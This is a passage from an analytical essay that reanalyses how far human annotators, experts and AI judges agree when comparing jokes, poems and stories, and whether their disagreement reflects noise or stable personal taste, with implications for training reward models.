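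The published agreement of 31.7% is the share of pairs on which all three people made the same choice, which was 19 of the 60. It would be far below chance if it were raw agreement, but three people tossing coins would be unanimous on only 15 pairs on average, and on 19 or more about 15% of the time.

Unanimity can be converted into raw agreement. When three people choose between two jokes, either all three possible couples agree or exactly one does. If $u$ is the share of unanimous pairs, raw agreement is

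$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.317 + \frac{0.683}{3} = 0.544.$$

Two of the annotators agreed 54.4% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected coefficient of about 0.09. Other annotators might have agreed less, because Ajayi and Mitra picked these three from 12 candidates partly for agreeing with one another in a trial round.

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412 and calls it moderate agreement. That figure includes the votes of an AI judge, a language model prompted to choose the funnier joke. The AI judge matched individual human votes only 52.4% of the time, so including it should have lowered alpha. Treating the votes as choices between two options gives an alpha of about 0.07 for the four judges.

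The higher value makes sense if each vote was recorded under the name of the winning model. The formula for chance agreement would then include all twelve models as possible answers, although an annotator could choose between only two in each comparison. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, but the formula would put chance agreement at about 19% and count the difference as real agreement. With the mix of models in this study and evenly split votes, coin tosses would produce an alpha of about 0.39. The observed votes would produce about 0.43, close to the published 0.412.

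Ajayi and Mitra (2026) say explicitly that they coded votes this way in *HumorRank*, which ranks nine models by the quality of their jokes. Three people judged 90 pairs of jokes, all chosen because both jokes were reasonably funny, and could declare a tie. Their alpha was 0.416, with values from 0.334 to 0.446 for individual pairs of annotators. Random votes would have given 0.44 if the nine models had appeared equally often and nobody had declared a tie, or about 0.35 if each annotator had declared a tie at random one time in ten. The published alpha could therefore reflect anything from no agreement beyond chance to a modest amount.

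This also weakens the paper's case for using AI judges. When Ajayi and Mitra added the main AI judge's votes to the human votes, alpha stayed between 0.43 and 0.46. They take this as a sign that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But alpha could take similar values if people agreed with each other, and the judge agreed with them, only by chance.

### What crowds have in common

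People who disagree about individual jokes can still give similar average ratings. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. In one answer to the prompt "a taxi driver who has awakened", the driver offers to make the traffic jam "disappear". The researchers took 200 prompts from two websites where users vote on the answers. For each prompt, they selected the answers with the most votes, the fewest votes and an average number of votes. Four crowdworkers then rated each answer from 0 to 4.

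| Human answer | Mean funniness | Mean empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the website | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Average number of votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The crowdworkers' averages put the three groups of answers in the same order as the website voters had. On one of the websites, voters could see how many votes an answer already had, so early votes may have attracted more. The crowdworkers' agreement with the voters makes it unlikely that the rankings reflect only this effect.

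The scores still overlapped considerably. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.65, as large as the difference between the average scores for the most popular answers and the middling ones. If the scores were normally distributed, about one in six scores for the most popular answers would fall below the average for the middling ones. As with the captions, the comparison also included some very easy cases, in this case answers written for a different prompt. Almost anyone can tell that these make no sense, and their average scores were by far the lowest.

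Of the other qualities the crowdworkers rated, "empathy", meaning how relatable an answer was, was the most closely related to funniness. People may therefore disagree about a joke because it describes a situation that one reader knows well and that means nothing to another. The averages can't show how often the crowdworkers disagreed for this reason.

Much more data is available from *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a rude or absurd card. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records from an online version where a player sees one sentence and ten cards and picks the funniest. Only one player judged each round, so the records can't show how often two players would have agreed, but they do show how well players' choices can be predicted.

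Picking a card at random would match the player's choice 10% of the time. Five recent language models matched it in 13% to 18% of rounds. A much simpler method, which ignored the sentence and always chose the card that had won most often in other games, matched it 19.11% of the time. A statistical model trained on the players' choices, with information about both the sentence and the cards, reached only 19.77%.

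These results would put a limit on agreement if 19.77% were the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach without knowing who is choosing. Suppose the players shown a particular hand choose card $k$ with probability $q_k$. The best possible predictor always names the most popular card, so it is right with probability $\max_k q_k$. Two players agree with probability

$$\sum_k q_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k q_k \sum_k q_k \;=\; \max_k q_k.$$

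Two players could then agree at most 19.77% of the time, which corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of at most 0.11. The true ceiling is probably higher. Including the sentence that the card had to complete barely improved the statistical model's predictions, although for a person the joke usually depends on how the card and the sentence fit together. A better predictor might reveal much more shared taste among the players.

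Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the language models matched some groups of players better than others. They linked 824 players to the sampled rounds, and some of these players had reported their gender, sexual orientation, race, politics and location. The models' accuracy did not differ substantially between groups, though the sample was too small to detect small differences. This is weak evidence that the groups share a sense of humour, because even if men and women preferred different cards, a model could match both about 16% of the time by choosing some cards that mostly men liked and others that mostly women liked. A direct test would compare the cards the groups chose from similar hands.

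### Poems and the author a reader imagines

You can learn even less about disagreement from a poem's average rating than from a crowd's ranking of jokes. A poem that every reader scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5. Much of the recent research on poetry compares averages, because its main question is whether readers like machine-written poems as much as human-written ones.

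Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, put that question to 126 native speakers of Czech, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers. The researchers took 16 published poems, some contemporary free verse and others nonsense poetry, cut each at a natural break, and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. They used both GPT-4.5's stanza and the poet's own, but no reader saw both versions of the same poem.

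Some of the stanzas would be hard for anyone to judge. One poem, by T. R. Field, is a mock prayer made almost entirely of invented Slavic-sounding words. GPT-4.5 continued it with a mix of invented words and real Slovak ones, and dropped the tone of prayer. GPT-4.5 also continued a comic poem by Emanuel Frynta about a man who drinks five beers. It kept the rhyme scheme and added more people going to the pub.

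Readers guessed whether a person or a machine had written each stanza, and rated how much they liked it and how playful, imaginative, meaningful and serious it was. Only 45.8% of the guesses were correct, and readers with more experience of poetry did no better. On average, readers rated the machine's stanzas as highly as the poets' or higher, but they gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed a machine had written.

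This result shows only an association, although Marklová and colleagues describe it as a bias. Thinking that a machine wrote a stanza may make readers like it less, or readers may dislike a stanza first and then conclude that a machine wrote it. The second explanation fits their finding that the more readers liked a stanza, the less likely they were to identify its author correctly. If readers assume that people wrote the stanzas they enjoy, they will often guess wrong when the machine's stanzas are at least as enjoyable.

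Readers guessed the author before rating the stanza, but they had already read it, so their opinion of it could have influenced the guess. To separate the two explanations, researchers can show everyone the same poem and tell a randomly chosen half that a person wrote it and the other half that a machine did. Readers' opinions of the poem can't affect which label they receive, so a difference in ratings must come from the label. This would show that belief can change a rating, but not how much of the original association arose this way, because readers may also infer the author from the poem's quality.

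If belief does change ratings, it will make readers disagree whenever they imagine different authors for the same poem. Suppose a share $q$ of readers think a person wrote it, and this belief raises their rating by $b$ points. If belief is unrelated to the other reasons for liking the poem, it adds

$$b^2\,q(1-q)$$

to the variance of the ratings. With evenly divided guesses and an effect of one point, that is 0.25. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, and so a variance of 1.44, about a sixth of the variance would come from ideas about the author. The effect would disappear if all the readers made the same guess, right or wrong. An accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't prove that they were divided over each poem, because they could have been unanimously right about half of the stanzas and unanimously wrong about the rest.

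This kind of disagreement matters most in datasets that mix human and machine writing without labeling which is which. Annotators who know that a model wrote both texts don't need to guess the author. In a mixed dataset, an annotator who consistently prefers human writing could appear inconsistent, because they would guess the author correctly in some pairs and incorrectly in others. A reward model would be trained on the annotators' pooled choices without any record of who they thought wrote each text.

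Similar confusion about authorship appears in other languages. Marklová and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which English speakers with no expertise in poetry identified the author 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for beauty and rhythm. They also cite a 2023 study by Hitsuwari and colleagues in which readers couldn't tell human Japanese haiku from machine-written ones. Haiku that people and a machine had produced together got the highest average rating for beauty. These ratings are averages, and a group can have a clear favourite while many of its members prefer something else.

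### Jokes beside stories

The fairest comparison between genres uses studies in which people chose between two texts. This excludes the studies of Czech stanzas and oogiri answers, which readers rated one at a time, and *HumorRank*, where ties and how the votes were coded make the result unclear.

| Texts compared | Judges | Raw agreement | Coefficient* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by strong models | 7 students | 51.9% | 0.04 |
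| Jokes by language models (Ajayi and Mitra, *HumorGen*) | 3 students | 54.4% | 0.09 |
| Captions ranked 30th and 300th (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 experts | 67.7% | 0.35 |
| Captions ranked 1st and 1,000th (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 experts | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Stories by a small model before and after training | 3 professionals | about 80% | 0.61 |

*Calculated from raw agreement on the assumption of two equally popular options.*

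Agreement varies far more within each genre than between genres. The students who compared stories and those who compared jokes both agreed only slightly more often than chance. The experts and professionals agreed much more, but they also judged different material, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from expertise and how much from the texts.

Some of the students might have skimmed the stories, but this is less of a concern with jokes. A joke of a few dozen words takes seconds to read, and the three students in *HumorGen* still disagreed on almost half of their choices. They may have been careless in other ways, but the length of the texts is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

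## Do expert readers agree more than ordinary readers?

When experts and ordinary readers judge the same texts, the experts usually agree with one another more. The difference is moderate for short poems. By a rough calculation, two published poets would prefer the same poem about 60% of the time, and two students about 54%. The difference can be much larger for literary prose. The two groups also like different things, so they differ in taste as well as consistency.

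Psychologists have long studied expert judges, and they often report reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9. These figures measure something different from the low agreement found for stories and jokes, so both findings can be correct.

### Judging creativity by consensus

Amabile (1982), in *Social psychology of creativity*, introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, a way to score creative work without first defining what makes it creative. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that agreement between judges replaces explicit criteria. A poem counts as creative if people who know poetry independently agree that it is, even if they can't say why.

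*The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) describes the procedure. Everyone in a study makes the same kind of thing, such as a story about the boy and girl in a drawing. Experts then score the stories for creativity, for example from 1 to 5. They work alone, without a rubric, and don't explain their scores. They use the whole scale and compare the stories only with one another, so a story that scores well among weak stories might score badly among strong ones. The researcher checks how consistent the experts were and averages their scores.

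In 21 early studies of collages, poems and stories, Amabile found inter-judge reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.93. She also checked that the judges weren't just rewarding tidy work. Their creativity scores for collages correlated at 0.81 with scores for novel use of materials, but at only 0.13 with technical goodness and −0.26 with neatness.

If experts agree this well, creative quality seems to be something a reward model could learn. Projects such as *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models on preferences between Reddit stories, rely on this being true. But agreement doesn't prove that judges recognise quality, because people who share a prejudice would also agree. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) make this point about nonexperts in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They trust expert panels partly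 because they take the opinion of a field's experts to be the standard for creativity in that field.

### How a panel can be reliable when its members disagree

The high reliabilities are for the average of a panel's judgments, which can be reliable even when the judges often disagree. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average from the number of judges and the reliability of a single judge, $r$. If the judges' impressions are normally distributed, the chance that two of them prefer the same one of two texts is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

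| Reliability of one judge | Judges | Reliability of their average | Two judges prefer the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5 | 0.27 | 52% |
| 0.07 | 20 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 40 | 0.94 | 60% |

If the scores of ten judges correlate with each other at $r = 0.30$, most researchers would call their average score reliable, but any two of the judges would disagree about which text is better in about four out of ten pairs.

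The formula can also be used to estimate a single judge's reliability from a panel's. Baer and McKool report that Amabile's panels averaged just over ten judges and ranged from 2 to 40. With ten judges, panel reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.93 correspond to single-judge reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.57, so two judges comparing a pair of texts would prefer the same one between 57% and 69% of the time. A panel of forty could reach 0.90 with a single-judge reliability of only 0.18.

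Most of the apparent conflict with the studies of stories and jokes therefore disappears. Still, even 0.20 is well above the 0.08 for the students who compared stories by strong language models. Part of this gap is probably due to the works themselves, since collages and poems by amateurs vary a good deal in quality.

### Poets and students

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether students could replace experts in rating poems. They used 205 "SciFaiku", three-line poems on a science-fiction theme, each written in ten minutes by a college student. Ten published poets and 106 other students scored the same poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

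The poets agreed with one another more than the students did. The students' average was more reliable, at 0.935 against 0.832 for the poets, only because there were ten times as many students. The published figures adjusted to ten judges per group are 0.575 for the students and 0.804 for the poets. The poets' figure should have stayed at 0.832, since there were already ten of them. A single poet's reliability is 0.29 or 0.33, depending on which figure is used, against 0.12 for a single student.

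The more surprising result is how little the two averages had in common. If the students had been judging the same quality as the poets with more noise, the averages should have correlated at about $\sqrt{0.832 \times 0.935} = 0.88$, because a hundred students are enough to cancel most of the noise. The correlation was 0.216. The students did share a view of which poems were creative, and the poets mostly didn't hold it. The students were also more generous, with a mean score of 4.47 against 3.09. (The results list a highest average of 6.88 from the students, on a scale that ended at 6, so the data contain at least one error.)

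Experts' and students' ratings matched more closely for short stories. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, repeated the comparison with stories students had written in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "Execution". Ten published writers, most with graduate degrees in writing or English, were again far more consistent with one another than student judges were, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71. One likely reason is that students read more fiction than poetry. Kaufman and colleagues still advise against replacing experts with students, because they consider a correlation of about 0.90 necessary for scoring individual works.

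Novices sometimes agree well with each other. In one of Amabile's studies, 14 people who didn't study art rated 20 collages, and the average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.93. That implies a reliability of 0.49 for a single judge, which is higher than the poets'. Some sets of works are easier to rank than others, regardless of who judges them.

Ordinary readers can even prefer the poems that experts rank lower. In a 2015 study by Lamb and colleagues, nonexperts rated 90 poems: 30 from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 that had received no praise on a website for beginners. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.33 between the nonexperts' quality ratings and the standing of the venue. On average, they preferred the beginners' poems to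 those in *Poetry*. But they rated poems from the better venues as more novel, with a correlation of 0.38, so they seem to have noticed a difference and disliked it.

Sawicki and colleagues then gave the same poems to two language models. Claude 3 Opus's quality rankings correlated with the venues at up to 0.87, and GPT-4o's at up to 0.82. These results show that the models can predict what editors choose, but the test had no panel of human experts, and it may have been too easy. The prompts told the models to list each poem by author and title, so the models could have guessed the venue from a familiar name. Amabile's technique keeps the authors anonymous. When the models instead sorted single poems into the three groups, with a prompt that didn't mention authors, the best correlation was 0.62. Language models may also do worse on longer texts. Sawicki and colleagues cite a 2024 study in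 which Chakrabarty and colleagues found that language models were less effective than experts at evaluating stories of about 1,400 words.

### Trained writers and general readers

The largest recent comparison found a much wider gap. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs). The writers and language models both wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI passages, without knowing which was which. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

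Some of the AI passages came from ordinary models given examples and instructions. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that Chakrabarty and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's books. For both kinds, readers chose the better-written passage and, separately, the one closer to the author's style.

| AI passages | Question | Kappa, trained writers | Kappa, general readers | Raw agreement, trained writers* | Raw agreement, general readers* |
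|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 | 77% | 55% |
| Prompted | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 | 83% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 | 84% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 | 82% | 76% |

*Calculated from kappa and each group's preference for AI passages, on the assumption that the votes were coded as "human" or "AI".*

The raw figures make the last row look quite different. About 80% of the general readers' choices on style went to the fine-tuned model, so two of them would often agree even if they never responded to the same details. Kappa leaves out this general preference. (The votes can't have been coded as "first" or "second", because a kappa of 0.26 would then mean 63% agreement, and people who choose the AI passage 80% of the time must agree at least 68% of the time.)

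The trained writers may have agreed partly because they recognised AI prose. They chose the prompted AI passage in only about a quarter of their quality judgements, while general readers chose it slightly more than half the time. The more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less the writers liked it, and general readers showed little sign of this. But recognition can't explain all of the writers' agreement, because their kappa for quality rose to 0.67 on the fine-tuned passages, only 3% of which the program flagged. The writers preferred the fine-tuned passages to human ones 58% of the time. However, there were only 30 fine-tuned passages, each used in three pairs, so a few very good or very bad ones could have produced much of the agreement.

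The general readers may also have paid less attention than the writers, which could account for some of their low agreement. They earned about $15 an hour, while the writers earned $75 for every ten quality comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two full-length passages contain 900 words, so someone could have skimmed both without being excluded. However, general readers had to write two or three sentences to justify each choice, and random clicking couldn't have produced a group preference as strong as 80%.

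Other experienced judges also agree well above chance. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), assessors who had already used the same scoring rubric for creative writing gave each story two ratings. The weighted kappa was 0.48, and the overall scores correlated at 0.58, about twice the value for a single poet in the SciFaiku study. The rubric and differences in quality between the stories may each have raised agreement.

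### Better perception or common training?

Experts may agree more because they perceive quality better. Years of reading could help them notice a cliché or a badly paced scene that others miss. Alternatively, they may agree because their teachers taught them to admire the same things.

Three results count strongly against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which everyone responds to the same quality and experts do so with less noise. If that were true, averaging the judgments of a hundred students in the SciFaiku study should have brought them close to the poets' judgments, but it didn't. On the prompted passages, trained writers and general readers leaned in opposite directions, and on the cartoon captions, experts who disagreed with the crowd often did so together. These results are still consistent with a stronger version, in which experts may perceive qualities that ordinary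 readers don't look for at all.

Comparing experts from different traditions could help show whether experts agree because they perceive the same quality or because they were trained in the same conventions. Suppose ten poets from each of two traditions rated the same poems, with a single-judge reliability of 0.30 within each group. If both groups perceived the same quality, their average ratings should correlate at about 0.81, the reliability of each panel's average. If they had learned different conventions, the correlation could be much lower, even with the same reliability within each group. A high correlation would be less decisive, because the two traditions might teach some of the same conventions.

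The existing panels can't settle whether expert readers agree more than ordinary readers, because the members of each panel had so much in common. All ten SciFaiku poets were alumni of the same poetry workshop and had answered a notice on its website. Chakrabarty's trained readers came from American writing programmes and judged passages by other writers from those programmes.

Research on visual art offers some support for both explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite studies in which expert judges of art agreed even across cultures, as better perception would predict. In one of Amabile's studies, however, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and at only 0.44 with psychologists' ratings. Common training would predict this difference, but with 22 collages it could be chance.

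Training can bring judges' ratings closer together. In a 2005 study by Dollinger and Shafran, five people with backgrounds in psychology received brief training based on how experts had rated similar drawings. Their ratings of 20 new drawings then correlated at 0.87 and 0.90 with those of five artists. The study had no untrained group, so their ratings might have been close to the artists' without training. Learning to match experts also doesn't show whether people have learned to see something real or to follow a convention.

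Both explanations can apply to the same judgement. Among the trained writers, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-written and being disliked. A reader must have met a phrase many times to recognise it as a cliché. Writing programmes may also have taught their students a shared view of how heavily a cliché should count against an otherwise enjoyable passage.

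Baer and McKool accept that experts in other times and places may reach different conclusions, but hold that the experts of the day are still the best judges available. The choice of experts therefore matters when training a reward model. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained the one in *Rewarding Creativity* on more than 4,000 story comparisons by professional screenwriters, and they acknowledge that it reflects those annotators' preferences. Poets or literary editors might have taught it to prefer different stories.

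## Is the disagreement noise or taste?

The agreement figures for stories, poems and jokes compare different readers with one another. They don't show whether a reader who chose one story today would choose it again next week. Without repeat judgments from the same readers, nobody can separate noise, which the same reader would not reproduce, from taste, which is a stable difference in what readers prefer.

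Psychologists have measured both noise and taste in judgments of faces, abstract paintings and voices by having people judge everything twice. Personal taste made up between about a third and three quarters of the variation in ratings that appeared both times. The evidence for creative writing is indirect. It suggests that some of the disagreement is taste, but it doesn't show how much.

### The parts of a judgement

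Suppose annotator $j$ gives text $i$ a score on occasion $t$. The score is a sum:

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + s_j + \tau_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores and $q_i$ is the text's shared quality. The annotator's severity, $s_j$, is how much higher or lower she scores everything than other people do. Her taste for this particular text is $\tau_{ij}$, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is momentary error, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* models this error by treating each rating as a random draw from the answers the same person might have given.

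*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), a study of facial attractiveness, explains the difference between taste and severity with three faces whose average ratings are 3, 4 and 5. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 every time, so she likes the third face more than most people do. Jessica rates them 1, 2 and 3, which is two points below average for each face, so she differs only in severity.

Jessica may use the numbers differently, or she may really like all three faces less. Hönekopp found some support for the second possibility. People looked longer at attractive faces, and those who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. In a choice between two texts, however, severity makes no difference, because it raises or lowers both scores equally. The annotator picks text A over text B when

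$$(q_A - q_B) + (\tau_{Aj} - \tau_{Bj}) + (\varepsilon_{Ajt} - \varepsilon_{Bjt}) > 0.$$

Requiring annotators to choose between two texts can add further disagreement, because an annotator who finds them equally good may pick one arbitrarily. This could happen often. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbot responses. They kept only creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy, and left out cases where the user thought both responses were bad. Users declared a tie 21% of the time. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92%.

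Annotators may also interpret the instructions differently. Asked "Which story is better?", one may choose the story she enjoyed more, and another the story she thinks most people would admire. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked about half of 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces by their own taste, and the rest to rate them as other people would. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. If some annotators judged by their own taste and others by what they thought other people would like, they would disagree about some paintings even if they all had the same taste.

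| Source of disagreement | Would it recur if the annotator judged again? | Noise, taste or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes, but it cancels in a choice between two texts | Neither |
| The annotator's own taste for the text | Yes | Taste |
| Momentary error | No | Noise |
| Forced choice between texts she finds equal | Not if she picks arbitrarily; yes if she has a habit, such as picking the first | Noise, or neither if it is a habit |
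| A different reading of the instructions | Usually | Neither |

### Two groups that produce the same votes

Suppose 60% of the votes on a pair of stories go to story A. Every reader might be undecided and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of readers might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. If each vote comes from a different, anonymous person, the votes look the same in both cases. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because they would still split about 60–40. Two randomly chosen readers would also agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time in both cases.

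These figures are close to real ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the seven students preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of their overall votes when GPT-5 chose how long to reason.

If the disagreement is noise, a magazine that prints only story A gives readers the story they would pick slightly more often. If readers have fixed tastes, 40% of them get a story they would reject every time, and the magazine could please them by printing B as well.

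Ratings have the same problem. With one rating per person and text, $\tau_{ij}$ and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ appear only as a sum. As Hönekopp points out, researchers can separate them only if people rate the same things more than once.

### How to tell noise from taste

The most direct test is to ask the same annotators again. Let $p_j$ be the chance that annotator $j$ picks story A. If her second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, she agrees with herself with probability $p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2$. Averaging this over annotators and subtracting the agreement between different annotators leaves

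$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j).$$

If every reader has the same $p_j$, the variance is zero, and readers agree with themselves no more often than with each other. In the undecided group above, both rates are 52%. In the group with fixed tastes, readers agree with themselves 100% of the time and with each other 52% of the time, a difference of 48 points. Any difference above zero means that readers have lasting differences in taste.

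Low agreement between people is hard to interpret without knowing how well each person agrees with their own earlier ratings. Hönekopp imagines judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.40 with each other's, but also at only 0.40 with their own a week later. These judges' lasting opinions are the same, and they disagree only because their ratings are noisy. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's, which leaves little room for personal differences. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room.

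If readers judge the same two texts again too soon, they may remember their answers, and researchers will mistake memory for taste. If the second session is years later, readers' tastes may have changed, which will look like noise. Researchers should also swap the order of the texts, or a habit of picking the first will count as consistency. Even a careful repeat test can't distinguish taste from a stable misreading of the instructions.

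Researchers can avoid repeating texts by trying to predict an annotator's new choices from her old ones. They compare two predictors, one that knows only how the group votes and one that also knows this annotator's history. If the history improves the predictions, she has preferences that carry over from one text to another. To see what this test can miss, divide taste into two parts:

$$\tau_{ij} = \sum_k w_{jk} f_{ik} + \delta_{ij}$$

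The $f_{ik}$ are features of the text, such as sentence length or a sad ending, and $w_{jk}$ is how much more or less than average this reader cares about each one. The remainder, $\delta_{ij}$, is the reader's liking for this text alone. A reader might always love one story because it reminds her of her grandmother's house, and nothing in her earlier choices would predict that. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence of noise. The predictor may also be poor, or the reader's history too short.

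Lasting differences should also leave a pattern in who disagrees with whom. If votes differed only through momentary error, all pairs of annotators would agree about equally often across many texts. Hönekopp found such a pattern when 31 Asian, Black and white judges rated faces from all three groups. The groups of faces were about equally attractive on average, but judges rated faces of their own group slightly higher, at 3.5 against 3.3. Momentary error alone would not produce family resemblance in ratings either. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* compares the ratings of identical twins, fraternal twins and unrelated people, and reports genetic effects that partly overlap between kinds of images.

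Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess why someone might prefer each of two responses, then grouped these reasons by meaning. The groups had almost no relation to whether a reason favoured the winning or the losing response, with a match of 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that users have no unified preferences and that some want detail where others want brevity. That may be true, but random votes would also give a result near zero, and the reasons were GPT-4o's guesses rather than the users' own.

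### Faces, paintings and voices

Hönekopp ran three experiments in which people rated faces from 1 to 7 and returned a week later to rate them again. He wanted to correct researchers who had taken the high reliability of a panel's average ratings as proof that people share a standard of beauty.

He measured the strength of personal taste with what he calls the beholder index. It is the variance due to personal taste divided by the variance due to personal taste and shared quality together:

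$$b = \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{\sigma^2_\tau + \sigma^2_q}$$

This version of the index excludes momentary error and severity. A value of 0.5 means that personal taste and shared quality matter equally. The table gives the index for Hönekopp's experiments and for the women whom Leder and colleagues asked to judge by their own taste. The last two columns convert the variances into choices between two randomly drawn pictures, assuming normal distributions.

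| Pictures | Beholder index | Variance due to momentary error | Two people would choose the same picture | One person would choose the same picture twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, 31 judges (Hönekopp) | 0.49 | 18% | 63% | 79% |
| Asian, Black and white faces, 31 judges | 0.56 | 22% | 61% | 76% |
| White faces, 100 judges | 0.44 | 19% | 64% | 77% |
| Male faces, own taste (Leder and colleagues) | 0.36 | 18% | 67% | 79% |
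| Abstract paintings, own taste | 0.74 | 23% | 56% | 76% |

Two people would agree about abstract paintings only slightly more often than the students in *HumorGen* agreed about jokes, but each person would be almost as consistent about the paintings as about the faces. People can therefore agree only about half the time and still have strong, stable tastes.

The index also depends on which pictures people compare. Hönekopp recalculated it separately for faces with similar, middling average ratings and for the most and least attractive faces. It was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the others. The variance due to personal taste was about the same in both sets, at 0.64 in one and 0.68 in the other, but the variance due to shared quality was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the others.

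If momentary error was also the same in both sets, two people choosing between closely matched faces would agree about 54% of the time, and one person would repeat her choice about 72% of the time. For the varied faces, the figures would be about 68% and 80%. Stories should show the same pattern if readers agree less about strong models' stories only because those stories are closer in quality. But this pattern doesn't prove that taste explains the students' disagreement, since careless readers would also agree about half the time.

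Personal taste seems to matter more for things people make than for natural ones. Leder and colleagues cite research by Vessel and colleagues that found less agreement about artworks and architecture than about faces and landscapes. In figures quoted in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, one viewer's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. But these correlations don't separate taste from noise.

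*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* included repeat ratings of voices. The beholder index ranged from 0.59 for speech addressed to infants to 0.75 for speech addressed to adults, with pop singing at 0.74. The listeners were also less consistent than people who rate faces. Their ratings correlated at only 0.49 with their earlier ones, so much of their disagreement was noise as well.

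How much personal taste affects a rating also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared judgement outweighed personal judgement when people rated something they could see directly in a face, such as masculinity. The reverse was true for less visible qualities, such as trustworthiness. Whether a story is moving is probably more like trustworthiness than masculinity.

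None of these studies of faces, paintings and voices asked people to judge written texts. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists work by Jirschitzka and colleagues on technical writing and peer reviews, which is closer but not fiction. Abstract paintings may also be a poor guide to stories. Leder and colleagues suggest that people agree less about abstract paintings partly because they show nothing recognisable. Most stories, however, give every reader the same characters and events.

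### The nearest test on texts

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students both compare and rate the same chatbot replies, which is close to a repeat test. A student's preferences in the two formats agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.50. Different students agreed with each other at about 0.4 in either format.

Students agreed with themselves slightly more than with each other, which could reflect stable taste. In simple percentages the difference is only one point, with students matching themselves 60% of the time and each other 59%. Changing the format probably made the students look less consistent than they were, so their true self-agreement could be higher.

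The size of two students' disagreement about a pair of replies in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. If lasting tastes had caused most of the disagreement, the same replies should have divided the same two students in both formats. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a student's severity affects ratings but not direct choices. Still, the low correlation suggests a lot of noise or a strong effect of the format.

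*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found substantial noise, as participants often reversed their slight preferences between chatbot responses. Neither result necessarily applies to fiction.

### Did the seven students have different tastes?

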